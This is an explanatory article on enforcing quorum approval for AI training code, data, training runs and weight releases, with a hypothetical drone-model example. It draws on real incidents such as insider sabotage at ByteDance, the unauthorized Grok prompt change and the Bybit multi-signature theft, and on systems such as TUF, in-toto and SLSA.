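# Technically Enforced Quorum Approval for AI Training Runs, Datasets and Weight Releases

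## Dual control as a rule and as a mechanism

Dual control, which armed forces also call two-person integrity, is the rule that no one person can complete a sensitive action alone. For example, a bank vault may open only when two employees each turn their own key. A quorum is the more general rule that at least m of n named people, called approvers, must consent before the action can go ahead. This is usually written "m-of-n", so a two-of-five quorum needs the consent of any two of the five approvers.

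The same rule can cover the making of a machine-learning model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts to make the model perform well. Anyone who can change the training code, the training data or the weights can change how the model behaves, and inspecting the finished weights will often not reveal the change. This is a problem for any company, but probably a worse one for an armed force whose model steers drones, because a foreign intelligence service has good reason to recruit an insider.

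An organisation can adopt dual control as a written policy that requires two engineers to agree before anyone starts a training run. Staff will usually comply, but anyone who ignores the policy can still start the run and may be disciplined only afterwards. The organisation can instead build a gate, a point in the pipeline where software or hardware checks for the approvals and blocks the run without them.

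A criminal case in Beijing illustrates the difference between a rule and a mechanism that enforces it. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a technology company told the staff of one department three times in the summer of 2024 to move their files off a server cluster, because the department would lose its right to use it. An engineer surnamed Wang confirmed that he had received the message. On 3 September he logged in to the cluster with his old password and used top-level administrator rights to force the deletion of another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after 89 terabytes had been deleted, including training material and models that the company had developed itself. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months. The company had a rule about who could use the cluster, but Wang's old password still worked, and he could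 delete the files without anyone else's approval.

### Three requirements for a gate

The standard test of whether a gate can be trusted comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. His panel worried most about what it called the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and so isn't stopped by a barrier around the system. An insider in a training pipeline is in much the same position.

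The panel's answer was the reference monitor: the idea that the system should check every attempt by any program to reach any other program, data or device against a list of what the user behind it may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson required three things of the hardware and software that carry out the check:

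- **It must be tamper-proof.** If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless. (Most people now write "tamper-resistant", which promises less.)
- **It must always be invoked.** If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** People have to be able to analyse and test it completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case. The second volume of the study, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, adds that the tests should be exhaustive if necessary.

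Anderson applied the test to the HIS 635, a computer of the time that ran the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Nor was the system tamperproof, since several teams had already broken into it.

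A quorum gate is a reference monitor with a stricter authorization rule. It checks whether enough named people have approved a given action on a given object, whereas the Air Force version checks whether a given user may write to a given file. The three requirements carry over without much change, and the requirement that the check always run is probably the hardest to meet in practice. A training cluster has administrators, maintenance scripts and recovery accounts, and by Anderson's reasoning any of these that can bypass the gate must be treated as part of it.

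Anderson's concept also assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that somebody guards the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Correct identification matters even more when approvals are counted, because a person who can log in as two approvers can supply two approvals. He also warned about "trap doors", hidden ways in that a programmer leaves in the operating system or the tools beneath the protected software. A quorum of approvers does not protect against a trap door in the gate's own code, so the people who write and maintain that code need watching as well.

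### Digests, signatures and attestations

To count approvals, a program needs evidence of consent in a form that it can check. Cryptography supplies it.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but altering one pixel in one image of a ten-terabyte dataset changes the digest of the whole dataset. Two files could in principle share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. An approver can therefore identify an exact dataset by its digest. For a large collection, it is convenient to list the files or settings with their digests in a manifest and take the digest of the manifest.

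Each approver holds a private key and shares the matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with a message to produce a value called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message, but not whether the approver read it first or whether the key had been stolen.

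Approvers should sign a record that names the exact object, the action, the context (which project, which cluster) and an expiry time, rather than a digest alone. Each field blocks one way of reusing the signature. If the record did not name the action, consent to use a dataset for testing would also serve as consent to train on it. Without an expiry time, last year's approval would still be accepted after reviewers had found a flaw.

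An attestation uses the same mathematics, but the signer is a system. A build server can sign a statement that it built a particular program from particular source code, and some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded. The value of the statement depends on where the signing key is stored, because an administrator who can copy the key off the server can sign any statement in the server's name.

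With these pieces one can write the gate's rule down. Let N be the set of n approvers and d the digest of the object. The gate permits an action if and only if

|{ i ∈ N : i has a valid, unexpired signature on (d, action, context) }| ≥ m.

The gate computes d from the file, collects the matching approval records, discards any that have expired or have a bad signature, and counts the distinct approvers who remain. It must then use the same bytes from which it computed d. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the file between the check and the use, and the gate would use a file that nobody approved. The check itself is a short program, which helps meet Anderson's requirement for something small enough to verify. The operating system, job scheduler and key storage around it are much larger, which is roughly the problem he found with GCOS III.

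### From code to release

In a hypothetical case, an armed force wants to update the model that guides its drone fleet because the current version handles snow-covered ground badly. Engineers have collected new winter footage and revised the training code. Each code change, new version of the data and training run needs approval from two of the programme's five approvers. Release to the fleet needs approval from three.

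| Stage | What it is in the drone update | What the approvers sign |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The training program, with its libraries and configuration files | Two approvals of one exact version |
| Data | The old and new footage with its labels | Two approvals of a manifest |
| Base checkpoint | A saved copy of the current model, from which training continues | Its digest, as part of the approval of the run |
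| Training run | The job that combines code, data, checkpoint and settings on a cluster | Two approvals of a manifest that lists all of them |
| Finished weights | The file that the run produces | Nothing yet; an attestation links the file to the run |
| Release | Sending the weights to the drones | Three approvals of the digest of the weights |

The base checkpoint is easy to overlook because engineers load it rather than write or collect it. A fault hidden in it can survive training on good code and data, so its digest belongs in the run's manifest.

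The finished weights pose a different problem, because their digest is unknown until the run ends and so nobody can approve them in advance. The two people who approve a run approve the procedure for producing the weights, and approvers consent to the file itself only at release. Checking whether the file on disk came from that procedure requires provenance, the record of which inputs, process and people produced an artifact. Release is also the last point at which a refusal can keep an altered model off the aircraft, which is a fair reason to ask for a third signature there. Two corrupt approvers could pass bad code, bad data and a bad run, but they would still have to deceive or recruit one more person to get the resulting model onto the aircraft.

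### Incidents at ByteDance and xAI

The two best-known cases of tampering inside AI companies are useful here because each involved a change that colleagues had not agreed to. Neither case involved a military system, and both companies disclosed only part of what happened.

The earlier one took place at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. According to social media posts, the incident involved more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that do the training) and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims overblown and said that its commercial projects, online operations and large language models were not harmed. The $10 million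 figure in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, also comes from social media posts.

ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. TechNode (2024) dated the alleged code tampering to June and July 2024 and gave the alleged motive as discontent over resource allocation. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) described the alleged target as the company's large language model training infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier statement.

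On a podcast in October 2026, Tian said he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze a fellow intern's jobs, and that he had done this about five times in about ten days (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*). He said the other intern had been stopping people's jobs at will and the group's leaders had not stepped in. A court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, and ByteDance has appealed. Former colleagues dispute his account, saying the interference went on for four months and hit two projects, one of them a video-generation effort of strategic importance to the company (凤凰网, 2026, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*). 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses, which supports the authenticity of their document but does not show whose account is right.

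The disputed points matter less for dual control than one might expect. Even by Tian's account, one intern repeatedly stopped a colleague's training jobs using access he already had, and he lost that access only after he was caught. If Tian is right about the other intern, leaving other people's jobs alone was at most a custom in that group. TechNode (2024) read the affair as a sign of weak security management in ByteDance's training processes, which seems fair. However, requiring a quorum to start runs would not have prevented the interference. The requirement would also have had to cover stopping or altering someone else's job.

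The other case concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A chatbot's system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Editing it changes the chatbot's behaviour immediately, without any training. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident."

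xAI had a review process, but somebody changed the live product without going through it. Perhaps the live prompt accepted unreviewed edits, or perhaps somebody used an exemption in the review system. The company promised to publish its prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and add measures so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as quoted by Cheddar. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change after it has gone live. Only the last promise would block an unreviewed change beforehand, and the fact that xAI had to make it suggests that the earlier process was largely a rule rather than a mechanism.

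Two months later Grok was producing Nazi references. This time xAI traced the behaviour to a 7 July update to an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. An approval requirement for the prompt file alone would not have covered that update, whether or not anyone had reviewed it. In the drone example, the equivalent mistake would be to guard the weights but not the software that feeds them camera images.

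### What official standards ask for

The main official source for such controls in the United States is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies pick their controls from it. Many entries have optional additions, called enhancements, and two of these deal with dual authorization. AC-3(2), under "Access Enforcement", requires dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation chooses. CM-5(4), under "Access Restrictions for Change", requires it for changes to system components and system-level information that the organisation selects.

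AC-3(2) and CM-5(4) both use the verb "enforce", which suggests a gate, but each lets the organisation specify what it covers. A drone programme could list "starting a training run" and "releasing weights" under AC-3(2), and the training code under CM-5(4), but it could also list something much narrower and still comply. Both enhancements require only two people, so the three signatures for release in the drone example go beyond them. NIST's guidance suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and it warns organisations about the delay where safety demands an immediate response.

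Neither enhancement belongs to the standard baselines, the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an agency gets dual authorization only if it chooses to add it. NIST is now drafting overlays, which are sets of controls adjusted for particular kinds of system, including AI. In an annotated outline for the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed the base controls AC-3 and CM-5 but neither dual-authorization enhancement, although it listed many other enhancements, including an automated response to integrity violations.

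The omission may mean little, because NIST labelled the list incomplete and asked for suggestions. Its two worked cases were predictive maintenance and the screening of job applicants, for which two-person approval may well be excessive. The outline also assumed systems of moderate impact, whereas the guidance of armed drones would presumably rate higher. NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers, which seems a more natural place for controls on training, and the whole series is due to be completed in 2027. The outline does recommend least privilege, with a separate identity for each training pipeline and service accounts that can reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. This limits how much damage one account can do, but it does not require a second person's approval.

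Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made a stronger proposal some years earlier. Its *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems and asked for it in all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying them. The company cited precedents in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance, and wrote that large technology firms already worked this way and that even young AI laboratories could do so. It also wanted governments to require the practice in their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers, alongside secure-development standards such as SLSA, a framework for protecting software builds.

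Anthropic described a different design from the one in the drone example. No employee would have standing access to critical environments. Someone who needed access would ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time and give a business reason. The coworker thus approves a person for a period, and that person decides what to do with the access unless another check applies. By contrast, an approval record with a digest covers one file and one action. Time-limited access suits repair work, where nobody can list the commands in advance, but for a release of weights, approvers can sign for the exact file. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was still putting two-party controls in place, and in 2025 it described a two-person requirement for access to its model weights.

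## How approvals are counted, and who can change the rule

In the drone example, the gate should release new weights to the fleet only after three of the programme's five approvers have signed. It checks this using only the approval records, a few small files that show who has consented. The rule fits on one line, but a mistake in any part of it can let one person release weights alone.

### Checking the approval records

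The check can run in seven steps:

1. Read the record. The gate confirms that no field is missing and that each field has only one possible reading. If it accepted a record with two "action" fields, the approver's screen might show "test" while the gate acted on "release".
2. Match the digest in the record to that of the file itself. The file's name proves nothing, because anyone who can write to the storage can put other weights under an approved name.
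3. Verify each signature. The gate uses the public keys on its own list of approvers, never a key that arrives with the record. Anyone can generate a new key pair and produce a signature that is mathematically valid.
4. Confirm that the keys belong to different authorised people. Otherwise an approver who holds two keys could make up a quorum of two alone.
5. Check the context and the expiry time, so that nobody can reuse an old approval or one meant for another project. The gate should also remember which approvals it has already used, since otherwise consent to one training run would cover ten.
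6. Count the approvers who remain and compare the number with the threshold for that action. The threshold has to come from the gate's own policy file. If it came from the record, an attacker could submit a record that asked for one signature.
7. Accept or refuse. If a file is missing or the checking program crashes, the gate has to refuse. If it opened whenever it failed, attackers would try to make it fail.

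*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol for proving that a person authorised an AI agent's task. The signed record names the person, the intended task, the work session and an expiry time, which by default is 24 hours after issue. A stolen record could still be used within its original session until it expired, so Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive uses. Two people can approve together by signing two linked records, and the verifier checks both. The protocol cannot detect a properly signed record whose summary misdescribes the action.

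### Thresholds in two working systems

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for systems that deliver software updates. Work on it began in 2009, and its core ideas came from research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. Much as in the drone programme, a remote device must either install or reject a file from a server that an attacker may control.

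TUF divides the signing among four main roles, each with its own keys and its own threshold:

| Role | What its signature covers | Rough equivalent in the drone programme |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys and the threshold for every role | The list of approvers and the policy file |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files that devices may install | Approval of finished weights for release |
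| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists of files | A record of which lists belong together |
| Timestamp | The digest of the snapshot file, which a program signs again at short intervals | A dated notice of the latest release |

In The Update Framework (TUF), roles that decide which files a device installs must not use keys that software signs with automatically. The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because a program uses it constantly, but someone who steals it cannot approve a new file.

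Each signed list has a version number and an expiry date. A device refuses a list with a lower version number than the one it already has, so an attacker who kept last year's signed release cannot bring back a model with a known flaw. The device also refuses an expired list, which limits how long an attacker can hide a newer release by blocking it. To keep a list from expiring halfway through an update, the device records the time when the update starts and uses that time for every check. A gate for training runs could likewise check approval against the time the run started, because a run may last for weeks and its approval only for a day.

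Under TUF, a device counts at most one signature from each key, even if the key appears several times. The Go library go-tuf, which implements the specification, once had a flaw in this count. It identified each key by a digest, and older versions had computed that digest differently, so one key could apparently appear under two identifiers and count twice. The test code in the patch, *fix(verify)*, sets a threshold of two and describes an attacker who steals the key of Alice, an honest signer with an old client. Before the patch, that one key would have been enough to meet the threshold. Anderson wanted the checking mechanism to be small enough to verify, but even this short piece of it contained an error.

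Even a correct count of keys does not show who holds them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes signed accountability records for AI agents that have halted. It requires signatures from k different registered principals and rejects a second entry from the same one. This check depends on whoever registers the principals, because registering one engineer under two names gives that engineer two votes.

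The other working system, *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), covers the steps by which people and machines make a piece of software. A project owner signs a "layout" that lists each step, the keys that may sign for it and a threshold. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, with their digests. The verifier first checks the layout's signature and expiry date. For each step, it then discards records with bad signatures, counts the rest and stops if there are fewer than the threshold. Finally, it checks that the files coming out of one step are the ones that went into the next.

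A threshold of two in this framework means that two parties did the same work and got the same result. According to *in toto*, the documentation for in-toto's Go code, the software compares the records for a step and requires the reported inputs and outputs to be equal. This is more demanding than approval, because two reviewers who sign the digest of a compiled program may both have trusted the build server, whereas two independent servers that produce the same digest have each compiled the program. The drone programme could use such a threshold when compiling its code, so that an attacker who took over one build server could not insert anything unnoticed.

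Both designs collect separate signatures. Threshold signature schemes such as FROST instead let several signers jointly produce one short signature. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), a paper on the software that robots install, considered FROST but chose a plain list of signatures. The joint scheme would need an interactive protocol to create keys and to sign, and it would tie all the signers into one system. A plain list also suits approvals better because it shows who signed, which investigators will want to know if a released model turns out to be bad.

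### The arithmetic for five approvers

A higher quorum makes an attack harder, but it also makes it more likely that too few approvers are at work when the programme needs them.

Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given approver over a year, by theft of the key, bribery or blackmail, and that the five chances are independent. With n approvers and a probability p for each, the chance of getting at least m of them is

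P(m) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Five approvers form ten pairs, so the attacker gets exactly two with probability 10 × 0.01² × 0.99³, or 0.097%. The chance of getting three or more brings the total to 0.098%.

The same formula applies to absence. If each of five approvers is away 10% of the time, again independently, and all five must approve, at least one will be missing 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and the quorum will fail.

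| Signatures required | Attacker gets enough approvers | The same, with a 0.1% shared failure | Too few approvers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.098% | 0.198% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 0.100% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.100% | 41% |

The percentages for single approvers are only illustrative, but the pattern holds for most plausible values. If the five chances are independent, requiring a third signature makes the attack about a hundred times less likely, but the gate is stuck for about three days a year instead of four hours. That trade-off seems reasonable for releases, which are rare and serious. For training runs, which engineers may start every day, two signatures are easier to justify.

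Adding approvers to the list also raises the risk. With ten approvers and a quorum of two, the attacker has 45 pairs to choose from and succeeds with probability 0.43%, over four times the figure for five approvers. Letting one person hold two of the five keys raises the overall risk from 0.098% to about 1.03%, because an attacker who compromises that person immediately has a quorum of two.

Time matters as well. If nobody ever replaces the keys, an attacker can steal one this year and another in three years. Over five years the chance of collecting two rises to about 2.2%. If every approver gets a new key each year and the old ones stop working, it is about 0.49%. (This helps only against stolen keys, since a bribed approver will simply use the new one.)

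The table's third column drops the assumption of independence, which is the weakest part of the calculation. The approvers may all use the same model of laptop and the same signing program. One administrator may be able to reset all five logins. Let s be the probability of a shared failure that compromises everyone at once. The attacker's total chance is then

s + (1 − s) P(m).

If s is 0.1%, a quorum of two has a total risk of 0.198%, about half of it from the shared failure. With a quorum of three, the total is 0.101%, and the shared failure accounts for 99% of it. Requiring all five signatures lowers the total only to 0.100%, and work stops 41% of the time. Halving the chance of a shared failure would nearly halve the risk with a quorum of three. Once a programme has a sensible quorum, it should therefore focus on giving each approver different equipment, software and administrators.

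### The Bybit theft

In the largest known failure of a quorum, the signers failed together. On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took virtual assets worth about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI (2025) attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the assets in a multi-signature wallet, a quorum gate that allows a transfer only after enough keyholders have signed. According to the security company Cyfrin, this wallet needed three of six signers. Under the 1% assumption used above, an attacker would have about a 0.002% chance of getting three signatures from six independent signers.

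The attackers appear to have compromised the machine of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet, according to an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, cited in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). This let them change the web interface that Bybit's signers used, so they did not need to compromise the signers one by one. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company that helped to investigate, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the interface displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The signers approved that transfer, but their valid signatures authorised a different transaction.

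There is good evidence that the breach began in Safe's infrastructure. DL News reported that Safe itself confirmed Sygnia's findings, which placed the fault there. Safe's confirmation matters because Bybit (2025) had an interest in announcing that its own systems were sound, and it had hired both of the firms that reviewed them, Sygnia and Verichains.

It is less clear how much blame the signers deserve. Fierman said they had signed without checking the full details on their hardware devices, the small separate gadgets that held their keys. That was a lapse, but such devices are hard to use well. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that designers built wallet signing for computers to verify, and that users often see only fragments of what a signature will authorise. Most signers will probably trust a clear sentence on a large screen over a string of code on a small one. A quorum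 does not help much here, because all the signers see the same false sentence.

Bybit's automated monitoring of withdrawals also failed to stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that when an attacker gains access by deception, the resulting transactions may look normal.

The remedy is to give approvers an independent view of what they sign. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that several independent signers each decode the exact bytes and check their effects, without relying on a display that somebody else controls. The paper compares this with a European payments rule under which an authentication code is valid only for a specific amount and payee. The proposal goes further by making each approval usable only once.

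In the drone programme, each approver's device would fetch the release manifest itself, recompute its digest and show in plain words what the signature would authorise. The device could list which files, settings and training run have changed since the last approved release, because nobody can judge a model from a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. This software should come from a different team than the system that submits the release.

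Five copies of the same viewing software would still share its faults. The programme could maintain two separately written viewers and require at least one approval through each. An attacker who took over one viewer could then deceive the approvers using it, but could not complete the quorum. A second viewer roughly doubles the work of writing and maintaining this software, so requiring both probably makes sense for releases and changes to the approval rules, but not for every code change.

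An AI agent that submits work for approval must also not have access to the approval keys. For example, in *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person approves with their own authenticator and the agent holds a separate credential.

### Control of the rule itself

Suppose that one administrator can edit the drone programme's policy file. She can add her own key, lower the release threshold from three to one, release a model and put the old file back. Every check in the list of seven would succeed. The quorum that protects an action is therefore the smallest number of people who can get it through by any route:

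m(effective) = min{ m(action), m(policy), m(keys), m(admin), m(override) }.

The five terms are the numbers of people needed to approve the action, change the policy file, replace an approver's key, replace or switch off the gate's software, and use an emergency override. If any one of five administrators can edit the policy alone, the attacker's chance of success is 4.9% under the 1% assumption. That is about 5,000 times the 0.001% chance that a quorum of three appears to offer.

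TUF deals with the problem by requiring a quorum to change the rule. The root file lists the trusted keys and the threshold for every role, including the root role itself. A new root file needs enough signatures to meet the root threshold in both the old file and the new one. In the specification's example, the first version has a threshold of two and the next raises it to three, so the new version needs signatures from at least two of the keys listed in the first version and at least three of those listed in the second. The old keyholders' signatures show that they agreed to the change. The new keyholders' signatures show that they are able to sign, which makes it less likely that a typing error in the list will lock everyone out.

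Each root file must have a version number exactly one higher than the last. A device that has been offline for a year downloads every version it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before. But it needs a genuine first version to start from, and TUF assumes the device shipped with one. For a training gate, several people should therefore install the first policy file together and compare its digest with a copy they obtained separately.

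In products built on the framework, changing the approval rule is not always harder than meeting it. Foundries.io, which sells a system for updating devices remotely, requires two signatures for a production release by default but only one for the root file, according to its documentation page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*. It appears that one root key holder could therefore assign two of their own keys to production releases and approve a release alone. Customers can raise the root threshold with the same command, and a root key kept offline is harder to steal. Still, anyone relying on the two-signature default should probably check the root threshold first.

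PingCAP, a database company, is stricter with the tool that distributes its software. According to PingCAP's *tiup mirror rotate*, a new mirror's root file has three signatures by default. After any change to the file, all the administrators must sign it again or users' software will reject it, so no single administrator can change the list of keys. However, any one of them can block a change by refusing to sign, and if each of three administrators is away 10% of the time, at least one will be missing 27% of the time.

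The power to block matters most when somebody has to remove a corrupt approver. Suppose that changes to the drone programme's policy need four of five signatures. Two corrupt approvers can then prevent their own removal. If changes need three, the three honest approvers can remove them, while the two corrupt ones cannot change anything by themselves. In general, an attacker who is one key short of a quorum holds m − 1 keys, and the remaining n − m + 1 people can still act only if

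n − m + 1 ≥ m, or m ≤ (n + 1) / 2.

With five approvers, the largest such quorum is three. A release also needs three approvals, so a threshold of three for policy changes does not let a smaller group get around the release rule by changing it.

Replacing an approver's key changes the rule, although it often looks like routine administration. If one person at the help desk can register a new key alone when an approver loses one, that person can become an approver. *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed extension to TUF, lets a group replace its own keys if a threshold of the old keys signs the new list. In its example, Alice, Bob and Charlie need two signatures among them, so two of them can replace a key that the third has lost. But a thief who holds two keys for an hour could install new ones and keep control after the owners notice the theft. A waiting period of a day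 or two, with a notice to every approver, would give the owners time to object.

Losing too many keys is dangerous in another way. In *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, Foundries.io warns customers that they must never lose the file with the root key. Without it they can no longer update their keys, and once the root file expires they cannot deliver updates to their devices at all. A quorum of three out of five tolerates the loss of two keys. (The loss of too many shares of an encryption key can be worse still, since it may leave nobody able to read the weights.)

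The in-toto software supply chain framework of Torres-Arias and colleagues is weaker on control of the rule. They assume that the attacker cannot obtain the project owner's private key. That is reasonable against outsiders, but the owner also writes the layout, which lists the keys and sets the thresholds, so a corrupt owner could reduce every threshold to one. The current in-toto verification tool can require several signatures on the layout, but all of them must be valid, so it cannot require just two of three. Whoever runs the command also chooses which keys to check against. If an engineer can run it with only her own key, she can supply a layout that she alone has signed. The command and the list of keys it checks against therefore need the same protection as the layout.

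To remove someone, the project owner has to publish a new layout without that person's key, which automatically cancels their signatures. Revoking the key in PGP, a widely used signing system, has no effect because the tool does not check whether PGP keys have been revoked.

All of this assumes that the gate runs the software its designers wrote. A cluster administrator who can restart the gate with the check switched off can bypass the quorum without changing the policy file. By Anderson's test, that administrator's account is part of the gate, so using it should require as many people as changing the policy.

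### Emergency overrides

An emergency override is a documented way to act without the normal quorum, usually with a log and a later review. An armed force will want one. If the new drone model starts to misidentify vehicles in fog while three of the five approvers are out of contact, people could die before a third signature arrives. But if any one of five duty officers can release a model in an emergency, the attacker needs only a pretext to bring the chance of success back to 4.9% on the 1% assumption.

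TUF's normal procedure has no such exception. When a check fails, the device stops the update and reports the failure. The nearest equivalent to an exception is the recovery procedure for when attackers have taken a quorum of root keys. The operators then have to replace the root file through a channel outside the framework, and the specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible. For drones, a technician would probably load the new file by cable. Anyone who can load a root file by hand can bypass every signature, so that job also needs at least two people.

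People often want overrides because of ordinary faults. A drone that has sat in storage with a flat battery may start up with the wrong date and reject a valid release. The TUF specification lists wrong clocks as an open question and suggests that devices may need a special mode for them. A mode that ignored expiry dates would make expired approvals usable again, so it would be safer to have two people set the clock together.

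A programme can also make the override narrower than the action it replaces. Withdrawing a model is usually less dangerous than releasing one, so one officer might have the power to ground the fleet or return it to an earlier model. Three approvers could sign a record in advance that names one well-tested older model and permits its use only as an emergency replacement. The officer would decide when to use that model but could not choose a different one. The version check would still have to accept the older model. TUF checks the version number of the signed list, not the age of the file, so a new list with a higher version number can name an older model.

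One person's power to stop something also needs limits. The ByteDance intern caused damage by stopping other people's training jobs, and an officer who can ground a fleet at will can do so on the day of an attack. Waiting for a second signature may take too long in an emergency, but the gate can notify all five approvers at once, let the override lapse after a few hours unless two of them confirm it, and record who used it. Someone other than the person who used the override should then carry out the review.

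## Two-person review of training code

In the drone update, the training code is the first thing that needs two approvals. Many companies already require code review, in which one of the author's colleagues reads and approves a change before it joins the shared code. The system that stores the code mostly determines whether one person can get around this rule.

That system is usually Git. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski et al., 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which about 94% of developers used it. Git saves each version of a project as a commit, identified by a digest of its contents and history. A branch is a name, such as "main", that points to the latest commit in one line of work and moves as people add commits. Teams commonly share their work through a hosting service, or forge, such as GitHub or GitLab. The forge controls who may move each branch,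 and a branch with such restrictions is called a protected branch.

### SLSA and its four source levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an industry framework for protecting software against tampering. It is voluntary. The SLSA project describes it as a set of "incrementally adoptable guidelines", and an organisation picks its own level unless a customer's contract demands a particular one. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November of that year, added a track for source code with four levels:

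| Source level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Everyone can refer to one exact version |
| 2 | Preserve the history and record who changed what, and when | Investigators can trace a change to an account |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules on chosen branches | Outsiders can check that the rules applied |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch | One insider should not be able to change the code alone |

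Only Level 4 requires two-person review. An organisation at Level 3 may have made it one of its own rules, but a customer can't tell from the level alone whether a second person looked at the code.

In version 0.1, SLSA required two-person review only at its top level, SLSA 4. That version's *Requirements* said that two trusted people, both with strong proof of identity, must have agreed to every change. Version 1.0, released in 2023, left out all the source requirements, and its list of threats says that it "does not address source threats". The SLSA project called this version "less ambitious" and explained that the source rules might still change in ways that would disrupt early adopters. Compliance with version 1.0, at any level, is therefore no evidence that anyone reviewed the code.

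Disagreement caused part of the delay. Three contributors to SLSA wrote that two-party review was controversial because large companies often enable it early, but a project with one maintainer may find it very hard to adopt. They put it at the highest source level so that small projects could still reach the other three levels. They also considered it the strongest available control against many kinds of source code tampering.

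### The Level 4 rule

SLSA's *Source*, the requirements page for the new track, requires two or more trusted persons to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The author counts as one of the two if she is a trusted person. If she isn't, two trusted persons must review the change. In the drone programme, an engineer who is one of the five approvers would need one other approver for her own change, and any other engineer would need two.

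The approval applies to the final revision. If the author adds a line after the review, somebody has to review that line too. Otherwise, she could get a harmless change approved and then add the harmful part.

It also applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository. Suppose an engineer writes a filter that discards nine-tenths of the footage so that a test run finishes quickly. A reviewer could reasonably approve it for an experimental branch, but on the release branch it would ruin the model. Moving the filter there requires a new review. (The rule leaves room for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch from main.)

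Reviewers must also see a clear representation of the result. For text, this means a comparison of the old and new lines. For images, compiled programs and other non-text files, a readable display is only recommended. A reviewer who sees only "binary file changed" can't give meaningful consent, so a training repository should hold as few such files as possible.

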